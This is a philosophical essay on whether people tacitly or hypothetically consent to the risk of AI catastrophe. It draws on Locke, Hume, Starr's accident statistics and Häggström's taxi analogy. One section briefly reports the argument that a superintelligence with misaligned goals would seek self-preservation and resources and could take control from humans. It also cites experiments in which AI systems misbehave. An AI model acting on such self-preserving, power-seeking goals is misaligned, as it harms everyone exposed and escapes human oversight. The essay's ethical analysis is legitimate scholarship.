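# Tacit and Hypothetical Consent to Global Technological Risk

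## What does it mean to say that people have agreed, or would agree, to a technological risk?

Consent is the permission people give for what others do to them, and much of medicine, law and commerce depends on it. A global technological risk is a chance of severe harm that some people create by developing or using a technology and that nearly everyone bears. Nobody has ever asked all those people for permission, so people who defend imposing such a risk may appeal to other kinds of consent. They can argue that people have already agreed through the way they live (tacit consent), or that people would agree if they were impartial or fully informed (hypothetical consent). Both arguments draw on old ideas in political philosophy, and both are unusually hard to defend when applied to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

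In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström begins with a passenger taking a taxi with two close family members. The taxi reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills all four of them. Häggström takes it that any sane passenger would decline.

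Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. The release was expected to give millions of customers a useful product, but it also carried a risk, of unknown size, that an AI would take control of the world from humans. Unlike the taxi driver, who asked his passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. GPT-5 came out that month without causing such a takeover, but this does little to show that the risk was acceptable, since the taxi would also land its jump 99 times in 100. Häggström is criticizing the whole policy of building ever more capable models.

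Besides the failure to ask, he sees two other differences between the cases. The taxi passengers know the probability of disaster, and the stakes with AI are vastly greater. He thinks all three differences call for more restraint from the developer than from the driver. These last two support that conclusion less clearly than he suggests, because the probability might turn out to be tiny and a powerful AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. The failure to ask is harder to excuse. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared technology executives to players of Russian roulette. If anything, the comparison is too generous to the executives, because players in the ordinary game risk only their own lives.

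There were such cases before AI. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and judged it very unlikely, though their report still called further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945, and the public had no say in it.

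### What consent does

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. For example, a physician who examines a man's testicles for cancer commits battery if the man has not agreed to it, but does nothing wrong if he has.

Consent is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A surgeon whose patient has agreed to an operation may not also try out an experimental procedure while the patient is under anaesthetic. One taxi passenger cannot waive another's claim not to be killed. A passenger who agrees to one jump has not agreed to repeated jumps, and if each carries a 1% chance of a fatal crash, the cumulative chance passes one half by the 69th. Häggström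 makes the corresponding point about AI. The level of risk a developer thinks tolerable for one model would presumably apply again to the next, and to every competitor's model, and the probabilities accumulate.

Consent counts only if the person gives it voluntarily, understands the relevant risks and benefits, and is competent to make that kind of decision, which a small child or an unconscious adult is not. Consent that meets these conditions is called informed consent. The requirement that it be voluntary at least rules out coercion, which means threatening to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree.

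Patients can give informed consent without learning every fact, and bioethicists disagree over whether doctors should disclose what the profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. People can also consent to join an early drug trial whose side effects nobody has yet discovered, presumably as long as they realise that the side effects are unknown. So the lack of a reliable probability for an AI disaster doesn't by itself rule out informed consent.

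A refusal has to meet a much lower standard than consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts. Doctors still may not force it on him. If that carries over to technology, people who object to AI for confused reasons have still objected, and nobody can count them as consenting. It may not carry over completely, because the patient's refusal harms only him, while a refusal of AI would also deprive others of its benefits.

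How much consent an act requires also varies. A busy nurse doesn't have to explain the remote dangers of a needle prick to every patient. Governments change traffic rules without asking every citizen, even though the changes affect how many people die on the roads. According to the encyclopedia, the need for full informed consent grows with the riskiness of an intervention, its impact on a person's life, the controversy around its values, and the conflicts of interest of whoever carries it out unsupervised. Building very powerful AI ranks high on all of these, but it also resembles traffic policy because it affects a whole population at once. Much of the disagreement about consent to AI is over whether to treat it like a risky intervention that requires full informed consent or like traffic policy.

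### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is agreement that someone gives through words or signs recognised as giving consent, such as a patient's signature on a form before surgery. Tacit consent is actual agreement that someone shows through conduct or silence instead, as when a nurse holds up a needle and the patient stretches out her arm without saying anything. John Locke made the idea famous in the 17th century, when he used it to argue that people owe obedience to governments they never swore to obey. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because they suppose she would agree if she were awake.

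A claim of tacit consent is therefore about what someone did, while a claim of hypothetical consent is about what they would do under some condition. The woman who stretched out her arm agreed at a particular time and place, so anyone who doubts it has to dispute what she did, what the gesture means in a clinic, or whether she was in a position to agree. The accident victim has not agreed to anything, so doubts about her case concern her values and whether being awake is the right condition to imagine.

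People often confuse tacit consent with hypothetical consent. Some countries take organs from anyone who dies without having registered an objection, and defenders of the practice call this "presumed consent". The phrase could mean that the dead person presumably did agree, which is far-fetched if she knew of no convention that treated silence as agreement. It could also mean that she presumably would have agreed, for which there might be decent evidence. Critics who call presumed consent a fiction have a good case against the first claim but a much weaker one against the second.

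Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, makes the same distinction between actual and hypothetical consent for technologies meant to alter the planet's climate. Wong counts both explicit and "implied" consent as actual. Implied consent, which is loosely related to tacit consent, is what an analyst infers from people's acceptance of something similar, such as a technology of comparable risk. Wong treats both as actual consent because people have really endorsed something, directly or indirectly. Hypothetical consent must instead get its authority from the fairness of the imagined conditions and the good sense of the imagined choosers, and philosophers dispute whether it then justifies anything.

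An express refusal rules out tacit consent but not hypothetical consent. A defender of hypothetical consent can always reply that the person refused because they were biased or badly informed, and would otherwise have agreed. This makes claims of hypothetical consent harder to refute and easier to abuse.

### Why not ask everyone?

Requiring everyone's actual consent would make these inferences unnecessary, but it would be very hard to live with. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that each person could veto anyone who wants to drive a car in their town, and the driver could veto the coal in that person's stove. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Wong notes that for technologies whose effects last for generations, the requirement would extend to people who don't yet exist. Even for a single country, Brian Green (2023), in *Should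 AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, calls a detailed consent form for everyone in the United States "incredibly impractical". Häggström reports Hansson's view that asking people without letting them individually stop the project should not be called informed consent, because it leaves them without the right to opt out.

Häggström accepts that the medical notion of consent fits large engineering projects poorly, but he does not conclude that AI companies may carry on. Even if their plans succeed, he expects havoc in every part of the labour market and a transformation of society at large. Proceeding without clear democratic consent seems to him an injustice against everyone. His remedy is elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters know the subject, but in 2025 he saw neither that focus in campaigns nor that knowledge among voters.

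The stalemate argument is also limited because its examples are small risks that people impose on one another every day. Hansson grants that rights against risk have to give way when probabilities are low enough, though he finds no principled cutoff. Proposals for the level at which a lethal risk starts to matter are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and he found hardly any above 1 in 10,000. The taxi driver's gamble is a hundred times that. It would be absurd to give people a veto over every risk, but it remains an open question whether they should have one over a substantial risk of killing them all.

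### How large a risk?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably severe and irreversible loss, caused by AI. The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Häggström argues that a machine could vastly surpass humans in the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, and that developers may build one before long, though he considers the timing the most debatable part. Unless they make sure that its goals fit human values, it may pursue other goals at human expense. His case for the danger from misaligned goals rests partly on theory, which suggests that a capable system will try to preserve itself and gather resources for almost any final goal, and partly on experiments in which existing AI systems misbehave despite their developers' efforts.

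Estimates of the probability vary widely. A 2023 survey, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who build the systems are also worried. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports more recent figures. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a figure above 10% for extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving,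 formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no period stated.

Averaging these numbers would be silly, because the people who gave them were answering different questions and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their answers against. Still, the median researcher's figure is five times the taxi driver's. For the question of consent, it is enough that well-informed people cannot dismiss the risk.

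### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from tacit consent needs five premises.

- T1. Everyone exposed to the risk of AI catastrophe lives in a technological society, uses its products or raises no objection, or else someone entitled to act for them has accepted the risk.
- T2. Conduct of this kind is a recognised sign of agreement to technological risk.
- T3. Those who agree in this way do so voluntarily, competently and with enough knowledge.
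- T4. What they agree to includes the risk of AI catastrophe.
- T5. Imposing a risk on people who have validly agreed to it does not wrong them.
- Therefore, imposing the risk of AI catastrophe wrongs nobody.

T5 is close to a definition of consent, and most people would accept it, perhaps with an exception for things like slavery that consent cannot normally justify. The argument is appealing because people do accept many risks without saying so, and a society that recognised only written consent could not run a bus service. But the other premises must all hold too, and the taxi case shows how easily one can fail. Getting into a taxi is a recognised way of agreeing to a drive, and the passengers got in freely, knowing that cars sometimes crash, so they tacitly and validly accepted the ordinary dangers of traffic. A driver who took this as permission to jump the bridge would be wrong only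 about the scope of their agreement, which corresponds to T4.

The argument from hypothetical consent needs no such history.

- H1. Under stated conditions, such as impartiality or full information, people would accept the risk of AI catastrophe for the sake of what AI could bring.
- H2. Everyone exposed would accept it, or enough of them would that their acceptance settles the matter for the rest.
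- H3. Those who impose the risk can know this well enough to act on it.
- H4. If people would accept a risk under those conditions, others may impose it on them although they have not accepted it.
- Therefore, developers may impose the risk of AI catastrophe.

This argument is strongest in a modified version of the taxi ride. Suppose the only passenger is unconscious and will almost certainly die unless she reaches a hospital across the canal within minutes. The driver can't ask her, but he knows that nearly anyone in her place would take a 1% risk of death to escape a near-certain one. Leaving aside the risk to his own life, he seems right to jump the canal. Someone who defends AI development on these grounds has to show that humanity is in a similar position, with a great deal to lose by waiting and no way of answering for itself. In the original case, the passengers are awake and would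 gain only five minutes, and the driver can ask them.

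## Does living in a technological society count as accepting its risks?

Anyone who claims that humanity has tacitly accepted the risk of AI catastrophe must identify something nearly everyone does and explain why it counts as agreement. Living in a technological society is the obvious candidate. Locke similarly argued that people consent to obey a government by living under it, and in 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to make a similar argument about dangerous technologies.

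### Locke's highway

Locke needs tacit consent because he claims, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people are naturally free and equal, and that only a person's own consent can subject them to political power. He also denies that parents can consent for their children. A father can attach conditions to the land his son will inherit, but he can't bind his son by a promise, because the son, once grown, is as free as his father was. Even a real founding agreement would therefore bind only the people who made it, and every new adult would have to give their own consent.

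Hardly anyone explicitly accepts the risks of living in a technological society. Similarly, the typical subject of William and Mary, who reigned when Locke published, never saw a clearly drafted contract to join political society, let alone signed one. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits* (2022), Locke needs "fancy and precarious footwork" to show that such people had consented.

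Locke's solution, in section 119, is that everyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws. The reasoning is clearest for land. People join a society partly to secure their property, so it would be contradictory to join while keeping their land exempt from the laws that regulate property. The land comes under the government's jurisdiction along with its owner. Whoever later inherits or buys it takes it on that condition, much as a house buyer takes on a neighbour's right of way across the garden. Locke then extends the idea to someone who rents a lodging for a week, to a traveller on the highway, and finally to anyone within the territory.

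The last case on that list involves little enjoyment. An heir can turn down an estate, and a traveller has at least picked a road, but a person who is merely present may not have chosen anything. Locke partly sees this difficulty. In section 117 he explains that people consent one at a time, as each comes of age, and so don't notice it and suppose it never happened. He intends this to explain why others think people are born subjects, but it is strange to call something an agreement if people don't notice themselves making it.

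Locke holds that people who have tacitly consented must obey the laws as fully as anyone else, but only while the enjoyment lasts. A landowner who gives up the land is free to join another society. Tacit consent also doesn't make people members of the society. Locke compares them to a guest who follows the rules of a family's house without joining the family. A foreigner can live under a government for a lifetime without becoming a member, because membership takes an express promise, which Locke treats as permanent.

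Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more modest version of Locke's theory against the philosopher John Simmons, its best-known modern critic. Davis reads Locke as a lawyer might, with residence in a country creating a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented. Express consent, on his reading, comes mainly from seeking to vote. This is easier to believe than the claim that walking down a road is consent, but it gives weaker support to anyone who wants to rely on it, because a resident who openly refuses, or who could not have known what she was supposedly agreeing to, can presumably show that she did not consent.

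Davis grants that the theory, read this way, fails four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of the duty to obey the law. He concludes that the tests are too strict, but one could equally conclude that the theory is too weak. *Locke on Consent* assigns to tacit consent the ordinary obligations to law that arise from justice, which are much the same for residents and foreign visitors. If so, a visitor's obligation may rest mostly on the justice of the laws and only a little on the visitor's supposed agreement.

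### From territory to technology

The strongest technological version of the argument follows Locke's reasoning about land. People in industrial societies enjoy antibiotics, electric light and cheap goods. The same system produces both these benefits and the hazards. The chemical industry makes toxic waste as well as medicines, and the freedom to experiment that led to vaccines also led to some dreadful mistakes. Someone who wants the benefits but claims exemption from the hazards is like a landowner who wants the courts to protect his estate but not to rule on it. On this argument, anyone who enjoys the benefits also accepts the hazards. Even small benefits count, just as Locke counts travelling on a highway as tacit consent to a government, so the argument applies to almost everybody. It also covers advanced AI, as the latest product of the same system.

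This is partly right. A woman who runs a refrigerator can hardly say that the power company wrongs her merely by generating electricity, with the ordinary dangers that involves, because she wants the electricity and knows roughly what it takes to generate it.

AI developers' relationship to her differs from a government's relationship to a landowner. In Locke's theory, the government that protects the land also makes the laws the landowner has to obey, so the benefit and the burden come from the same party. The company that makes her antibiotics is not the company building superintelligence, and taking the antibiotics does not bring her into any arrangement with the AI company. (A customer who pays for a chatbot at least deals with its developer.) A defender can reply that the true supplier is the whole system of research and private enterprise, but then her acceptance has no limit. It would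 also cover a laboratory that engineered a lethal virus, and nobody thinks people consent to that by taking medicine.

Another problem is that Locke's tacit consent is consent to obey laws, not to bear technological risks. A traveller on the highway has to follow the rules of the road but keeps the right not to be run over. Like the taxi passengers, travellers accept only the ordinary dangers of traffic.

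Locke lets a brief enjoyment of a government's territory have permanent consequences. For example, the government may hang a traveller for a murder he commits on its highway. This doesn't help show that people who live in a technological society accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the traveller could have avoided hanging by obeying the law, but good behaviour doesn't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe.

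Hundreds of millions of people still live without electricity and enjoy few of the benefits of technology, but an AI catastrophe would kill them as surely as it would kill anyone in California. Locke would say that they owe obedience to whatever government they live under, but he gives no reason to think that they owe anything to a distant industry whose products they have never used. Even people who enjoy many of those benefits would only have the standing of Locke's house guest, and a host may not risk a guest's life on a business venture just because the guest ate dinner.

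### Can anyone consent to a lethal risk?

Locke sets a further limit on consent, whether tacit or express. In sections 23 and 135 he argues that people can't give anyone absolute, arbitrary power to take their lives at will, because they don't have that power themselves. They lack it, he thinks, because they belong to the God who made them. In section 135 he applies this argument to legislatures. A legislature gets its power from the members of society, who had no such power to give, so it may act only for the public good and never has a right to destroy its subjects.

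Locke forbids consent to arbitrary power, whatever the probability of death. He can't have meant to forbid consent to every lethal risk, since that would rule out surgery and sea voyages. In section 139 he accepts that an army officer may order a soldier into a breach where the soldier is almost sure to die, although the officer may not take a penny of the soldier's money. Locke does not consider this enormous power arbitrary, because it exists to preserve the army and the commonwealth and goes no further than that purpose requires.

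On this view, much depends on how AI developers get their power to endanger people and what they use it for. If a company decides for itself how much risk of killing everyone to accept, partly for profit and under no law written to govern such risks, its power looks fairly arbitrary in Locke's sense. A company working under such a law to cure fatal diseases would have a better case, since it would be trying to preserve the same people it endangered.

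A superintelligence that escaped human control would be a much clearer example. It could take anyone's life whenever that suited its goals, which nearly matches Locke's definition of the power that consent cannot create. But risking falling under such a power is different from submitting to it. Merchants in Locke's day sailed through waters where pirates enslaved captured crews, but they did not enslave themselves by setting out. So Locke's principle forbids deliberately handing humanity's fate to a machine with unlimited power, but it doesn't clearly forbid a gamble that might end that way. Readers who reject his theology may not accept even the ban on deliberate surrender, at least for people who choose it only for themselves.

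### Starr's accident statistics

Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly inferred acceptance from conduct. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, he tried to work out how much risk people will accept from a technology by looking at how much they had already put up with. Economists call this approach revealed preference. He wrote that the public "is willing to accept" certain risks, which is close to a claim of tacit consent.

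MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, considers the consent of the people affected the most promising justification for central decisions that impose risks, but nobody can collect it from a whole population. Accident records already exist, which makes them attractive to officials as indirect evidence of consent.

According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Starr's method assumes that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from the public use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe Starr's more ambitious underlying assumption that society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity.

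Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure for several activities, put a dollar value on each activity's benefit, and plotted risk against benefit. He drew three main conclusions. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for how much other risk was acceptable.

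The first conclusion would make it harder for AI developers to argue that people accept the risk of AI catastrophe, because that risk is involuntary for nearly everybody. The cube law would help the developers, because it implies that if AI were worth ten times as much to people as electricity, they would accept a thousand times the risk.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that most of the relationships he reported did not hold. Part of his evidence for the cube law was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. Because miners are paid mainly for the work itself, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic work and counted only the rest as payment for danger. The relationship between risk and benefit then became roughly linear. Larger coal mines also paid better than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so wages depended on other things too.

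For voluntary activities in general, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 rather than 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Whether driving is involuntary is debatable. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, the exponent was about 6. For a technology with ten times the benefit, the straight line allows ten times the risk, the voluntary curve about 63 times and the involuntary curve a million times.

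The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so the ratio between them is not constant. Otway and Cohen considered any numerical ratio speculative, but they did agree that people care about being able to control and avoid a risk.

The dollar values were also uncertain. Starr estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year from how far national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utility industry. If the cube law held, that tenfold difference in benefit would become a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen did not blame Starr for these problems, since he had attached proper caveats, but other people had started to treat his curves as something like laws of human behaviour.

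### Asking people instead

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried a more direct method in 1978. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily.

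Participants generally thought existing risks were too high, whereas they should have thought most of them about right if society had already found the right balance. Their ratings of existing risk also had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit. A relationship appeared once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants called acceptable. People were willing to tolerate more danger from more beneficial activities, as Starr had said, but they did not think existing risk levels reflected this.

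The sample was small and came from a single civic organisation, and respondents could say that power stations ought to be safer without giving anything up, unlike the people whose choices Starr studied. But Slovic and colleagues report that later studies also consistently found people dissatisfied with current levels of risk. Voluntariness was less central in those studies than in Starr's work, and familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge of the risk and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect acceptance.

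People may have consented despite these findings, just as a passenger can think the fare is too high and still agree to pay it. But the surveys do undermine the inference Starr needed, from what people put up with to what they find acceptable. On Davis's reading of Locke, they also count against presuming consent, though less than an outright refusal would.

Nuclear power is the most useful case for thinking about AI. *Rating the Risks* compared how experts and three groups of laypeople judged the same 30 items. League of Women Voters members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it much lower. It scored at or near the worst extreme on every undesirable characteristic, including being involuntary, unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter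 expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment, had concluded that the worst credible accident would kill only 3,300 people promptly, and put the chance of such an accident that year at about one in two million.

The respondents all used electricity, and they rated electricity from other sources as more voluntary, less catastrophic and less risky than nuclear power. They may have been badly wrong about reactors, but using electricity had not led them to accept even this way of generating it. It would therefore be odd to infer from their use of electricity that they accepted the risk of a superintelligence.

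### Did anyone choose?

Both Starr and Locke assume that there was a choice to interpret, but the political theorist Langdon Winner doubts that there usually is one. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he describes "technological somnambulism". According to a review in boundary 2 online, he means that many people willingly sleepwalk while technology reshapes the world around them. They pay attention to what a device is for but rarely ask how it will change the way they live. A family that buys a car to get to work isn't choosing a city in which nobody can get to work without one, though enough such purchases may produce it.

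Winner blames this partly on the beliefs that technologies are neutral tools and that technological change is inevitable. He rejects both. According to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a lecturer's outline of one of the book's essays, he objects that the belief in inevitability ignores genuine choices that come up along the way. In his view, people have these choices but mostly don't make them.

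Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism* cites the Amish as a group that chooses which technologies to adopt. They installed a single telephone in the centre of the community for emergencies, but they have been among the fastest adopters of solar power, which fits their values. An Amish community that debated the telephone before installing one could fairly be said to have accepted it, but it is much harder to say when everyone else accepted the smartphone.

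Winner probably overstates how unthinkingly people accept technology. Americans fought bitterly over nuclear power, and people now argue about AI constantly. His word "willingly" also lets opponents reply that many people who came to depend on cars without deciding to would still want them if they knew the whole history. That may well be true, but it supports a claim of hypothetical consent, not tacit consent.

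### Why past tolerance is a poor guide to AI

Past tolerance of a risk is still some evidence that people will accept a similar one. If people have flown for decades at a known accident rate and keep buying tickets, an airline can reasonably presume that they will accept a new aircraft with a similar rate. The new aircraft resembles the old ones, its passengers know roughly what could happen, and if it proved more dangerous than expected, many people would still be alive to change their minds.

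With a risk of extinction, the last condition fails. Starr's supposed balance came from trial and error, and societies did make cars and aircraft safer after people died in them. Human extinction would leave nobody to correct the error or record it, so existing accident records can't show how people respond to such an event. Even a past gamble on that scale would prove little if the public didn't know about it, as with the worry that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Otway and Cohen doubted that old preferences would last in a society that technology was changing so fast, even though they had far smaller changes in mind.

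Starr's measure of risk would also miss much of what is at stake. Suppose AI carries a 5% chance of human extinction, spread evenly over fifty years. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to each person's annual chance of dying. In Starr's time close to 1% of Americans died each year, most of them from disease, so the added risk would look modest by his measure. But unlike disease, extinction would leave no survivors and would prevent all the generations that might have followed. Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople's judgments of risk are sensitive to catastrophic potential and threats to future generations, neither of which appears in a death rate per hour of exposure.

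A defender of AI development can still argue, more narrowly, that people accept the risk that a new AI system will fail or be misused by criminals. People who have lived with computers for decades know that existing software carries these risks, and most of them keep using it. That is some evidence that they would accept similar risks from AI, but hardly evidence that they accept a chance of being killed by it.

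## Can people consent to a risk they cannot escape?

Locke's account of tacit consent allows people to leave. According to section 121 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, a landowner who sells his land is free to join another commonwealth or to agree with others to start a new one *in vacuis locis*, in any unoccupied place they can find. Locke thought this was ordinary, and he points to the many small states of early history, which he believed people had founded by leaving the families and governments they grew up under, for as long as there was room. If people can leave like this, those who stay have turned down an alternative, so their staying looks more like agreement.

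People can't escape the risk of AI catastrophe by emigrating to a country that bans advanced AI or founding a settlement without computers, because they can still die from a system built elsewhere. Anyone who claims that people have tacitly accepted this risk therefore has to show that they can voluntarily agree to something they can't escape. Philosophers have argued about a milder version of this problem since the 18th century, because most people can't easily leave their country either.

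### Hume's ship

Residence theory is the view that adults consent to a state's authority by continuing to live in its territory. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the most famous objection to it in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argues that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares this person to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. He thinks the man does not freely consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard.

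Just before this, Hume also argues that staying can imply consent only where a person "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth. They would deny having chosen anything, so it would be absurd to infer a choice from their staying.

A person can have a choice without believing that he has it. A rich merchant who speaks four languages could leave his country tomorrow, but if it has never occurred to him that his allegiance is up to him, then on Hume's view he hasn't consented to it by staying. A woman who decides to spend the evening at home, not knowing that somebody has blocked her doors, wrongly believes that she has a choice. With AI, nearly everyone lacks both the choice and the belief. Hardly anybody thinks she can decide whether a company builds superintelligence, and anyone who did would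 usually be wrong.

In *Consent by Residence*, the philosopher Stephen Puryear (2019) answers the point about belief by arguing that people can consent without knowing it, provided that others could reasonably expect them to know. Educated adults understand that they submit to local law when they travel abroad. He thinks they can easily infer that they also submit to the law at home by freely remaining there, and that those who don't have no excuse. This expects a lot of ordinary residents, but travellers do at least learn that the law changes at the border. Nobody has ever escaped the risk of AI catastrophe by crossing a border, so no such experience has taught anyone that staying home means accepting that risk.

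Hume's ship exaggerates how little choice residents have, since emigrating is seldom fatal. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, John Simmons (1979) discusses the philosopher Joseph Tussman's view that if a state formally asked its residents to consent or emigrate, their choice would still be voluntary even though emigrating is unpleasant. Tussman argued that to deny this is to confuse convenience with necessity. Simmons doubts that such a choice would be enough, even if the state paid for poor people to move, because most people value their home, family and friends above all and can't take these with them. He also asks whether a prisoner freely chooses to stay in prison if he could get moved to a hospital by wounding himself badly with a knife. Simmons allows that staying might be voluntary in some sense, but denies that it is a sign of consent when refusing would mean losing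 so much.

Tussman's reply doesn't help with AI, because people have no alternative to staying, even an unpleasant one. Hume's ship is no longer an exaggeration and, if anything, is too mild a comparison. The man who leaps overboard at least gets away from the captain, but dying is no escape for people exposed to an AI catastrophe, because death is the harm they want to avoid.

### The locked room

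Having no exit doesn't always rule out consent, however. The woman with the blocked doors comes from a 2010 essay by Simmons, which Puryear quotes, and Simmons grants that she may freely choose to stay in. In this refined version of the objection, consent typically fails to bind people if they give it *only* because they have no alternative, especially if others removed the alternatives to compel it. Simmons adds that a state exploits people's vulnerability when it makes them choose between consenting and emigrating, even if it doesn't quite coerce them.

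Puryear accepts the principle and uses it to defend the residence theory. He borrows a case from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man couldn't leave if he tried, but he prefers to stay, so Locke concludes that he stays voluntarily. Puryear contrasts this case with an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which someone climbs a tree to escape a flood. She chooses the tree only because the water is worse, so she acts under duress.

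Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies are like the man in the room. They find life in their country attractive in itself, because of patriotism, attachment to people and places, or even inertia, and they would turn down an easy chance to move. If so, being unable to leave is not the only reason they stay. The state also doesn't exploit them by treating their residence as consent, just as whoever locked the door doesn't exploit a man who would have walked in on his own.

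The theory doesn't cover people who want to leave and can't, or people whom brainwashing has made content. Puryear guesses, without citing a survey, that the first group is "probably less than ten percent" of people in the United States. He also counts people who stay out of inertia as attracted to staying, which is generous. He acknowledges that his defence requires that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise, though he reports that most philosophers believe this. Still, he is right that an artisan who loves his village and would never dream of leaving it doesn't stay there for lack of the fare, a point that Hume's ship analogy obscures.

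Hume also considered contented subjects. He notes that in the Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people changed the royal succession for nearly ten million. He doesn't doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly, but he denies that the choice was left to them. People can be happy with a decision they had no part in, just as the man in the locked room is happy there without having agreed to be locked in.

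### Dynamite in the cellar

Suppose that while the man is enjoying his friend's company, the owner of the house starts storing dynamite in the cellar. The man goes on talking happily. He is still in the room voluntarily, but he hasn't agreed to the dynamite. He wants to be with his friend, and would presumably prefer that there were no explosives. In the same way, people want to go on living on Earth because their families, their work and everything else they care about are here, which doesn't mean they want a new hazard.

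Puryear draws much the same distinction in a footnote, where he claims that most residents willingly remain within the state but does not claim that they willingly accept its authority. His theory connects the two through the supposed common knowledge that staying counts as consent. He illustrates this with a party example adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer. The host announces that guests may stay as late as they like, but that anyone there past ten o'clock agrees to have their credit card charged for cleaning. A guest who hears this, loses track of time and is still there at half past ten has to pay.

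The host can charge the guest because the host owned the house and announced his terms in advance, and guests who disliked them could go home. No AI developer has announced that anyone still on Earth by a certain date agrees to its risks, and people who objected to such an announcement would have nowhere else to go.

Even when guests can leave, it matters that the host owns the house. Huemer (Cato Unbound, 2013) rejects the reply that people who don't want a government should move to Antarctica. That reply assumes the state has a right to exclude them from its territory. Nobody can establish that right without first showing that the state has legitimate authority, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. He compares the state to the leader of a protection racket who claims that his victims agreed to pay by living in their own houses. Defenders of the state may find some independent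 basis for its claim to territory, but an AI company has no such claim to the Earth. If it offered everyone free passage to a safe and comfortable colony on Mars, the people who stayed behind would still not have accepted its risks, because the company had no right to make them choose.

Even if staying isn't an act of consent, it can be evidence that people accept a risk, provided they could have left. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Huemer holds that an act indicates agreement to an arrangement only if the person thinks that not doing it would leave them out of the arrangement. Suppose a chemical plant opens in a town of 1,000 people, half of whom accept the danger and half of whom object. If four in five objectors move away and everyone else stays, 500 of the remaining 600 people, or 83%, accept the plant, so staying is decent evidence of acceptance. If nobody can move, all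 1,000 remain, including the 500 who object, so staying is no evidence of what they think of the plant.

Hume imagines a usurper who rules so firmly for ten or a dozen years that nobody rebels or even murmurs, though the people hate him and live under him "from necessity". Then their old prince returns with an army, and they welcome him with joy. If residence is tacit consent, they consented to the usurper as much as to the prince, since they lived under both.

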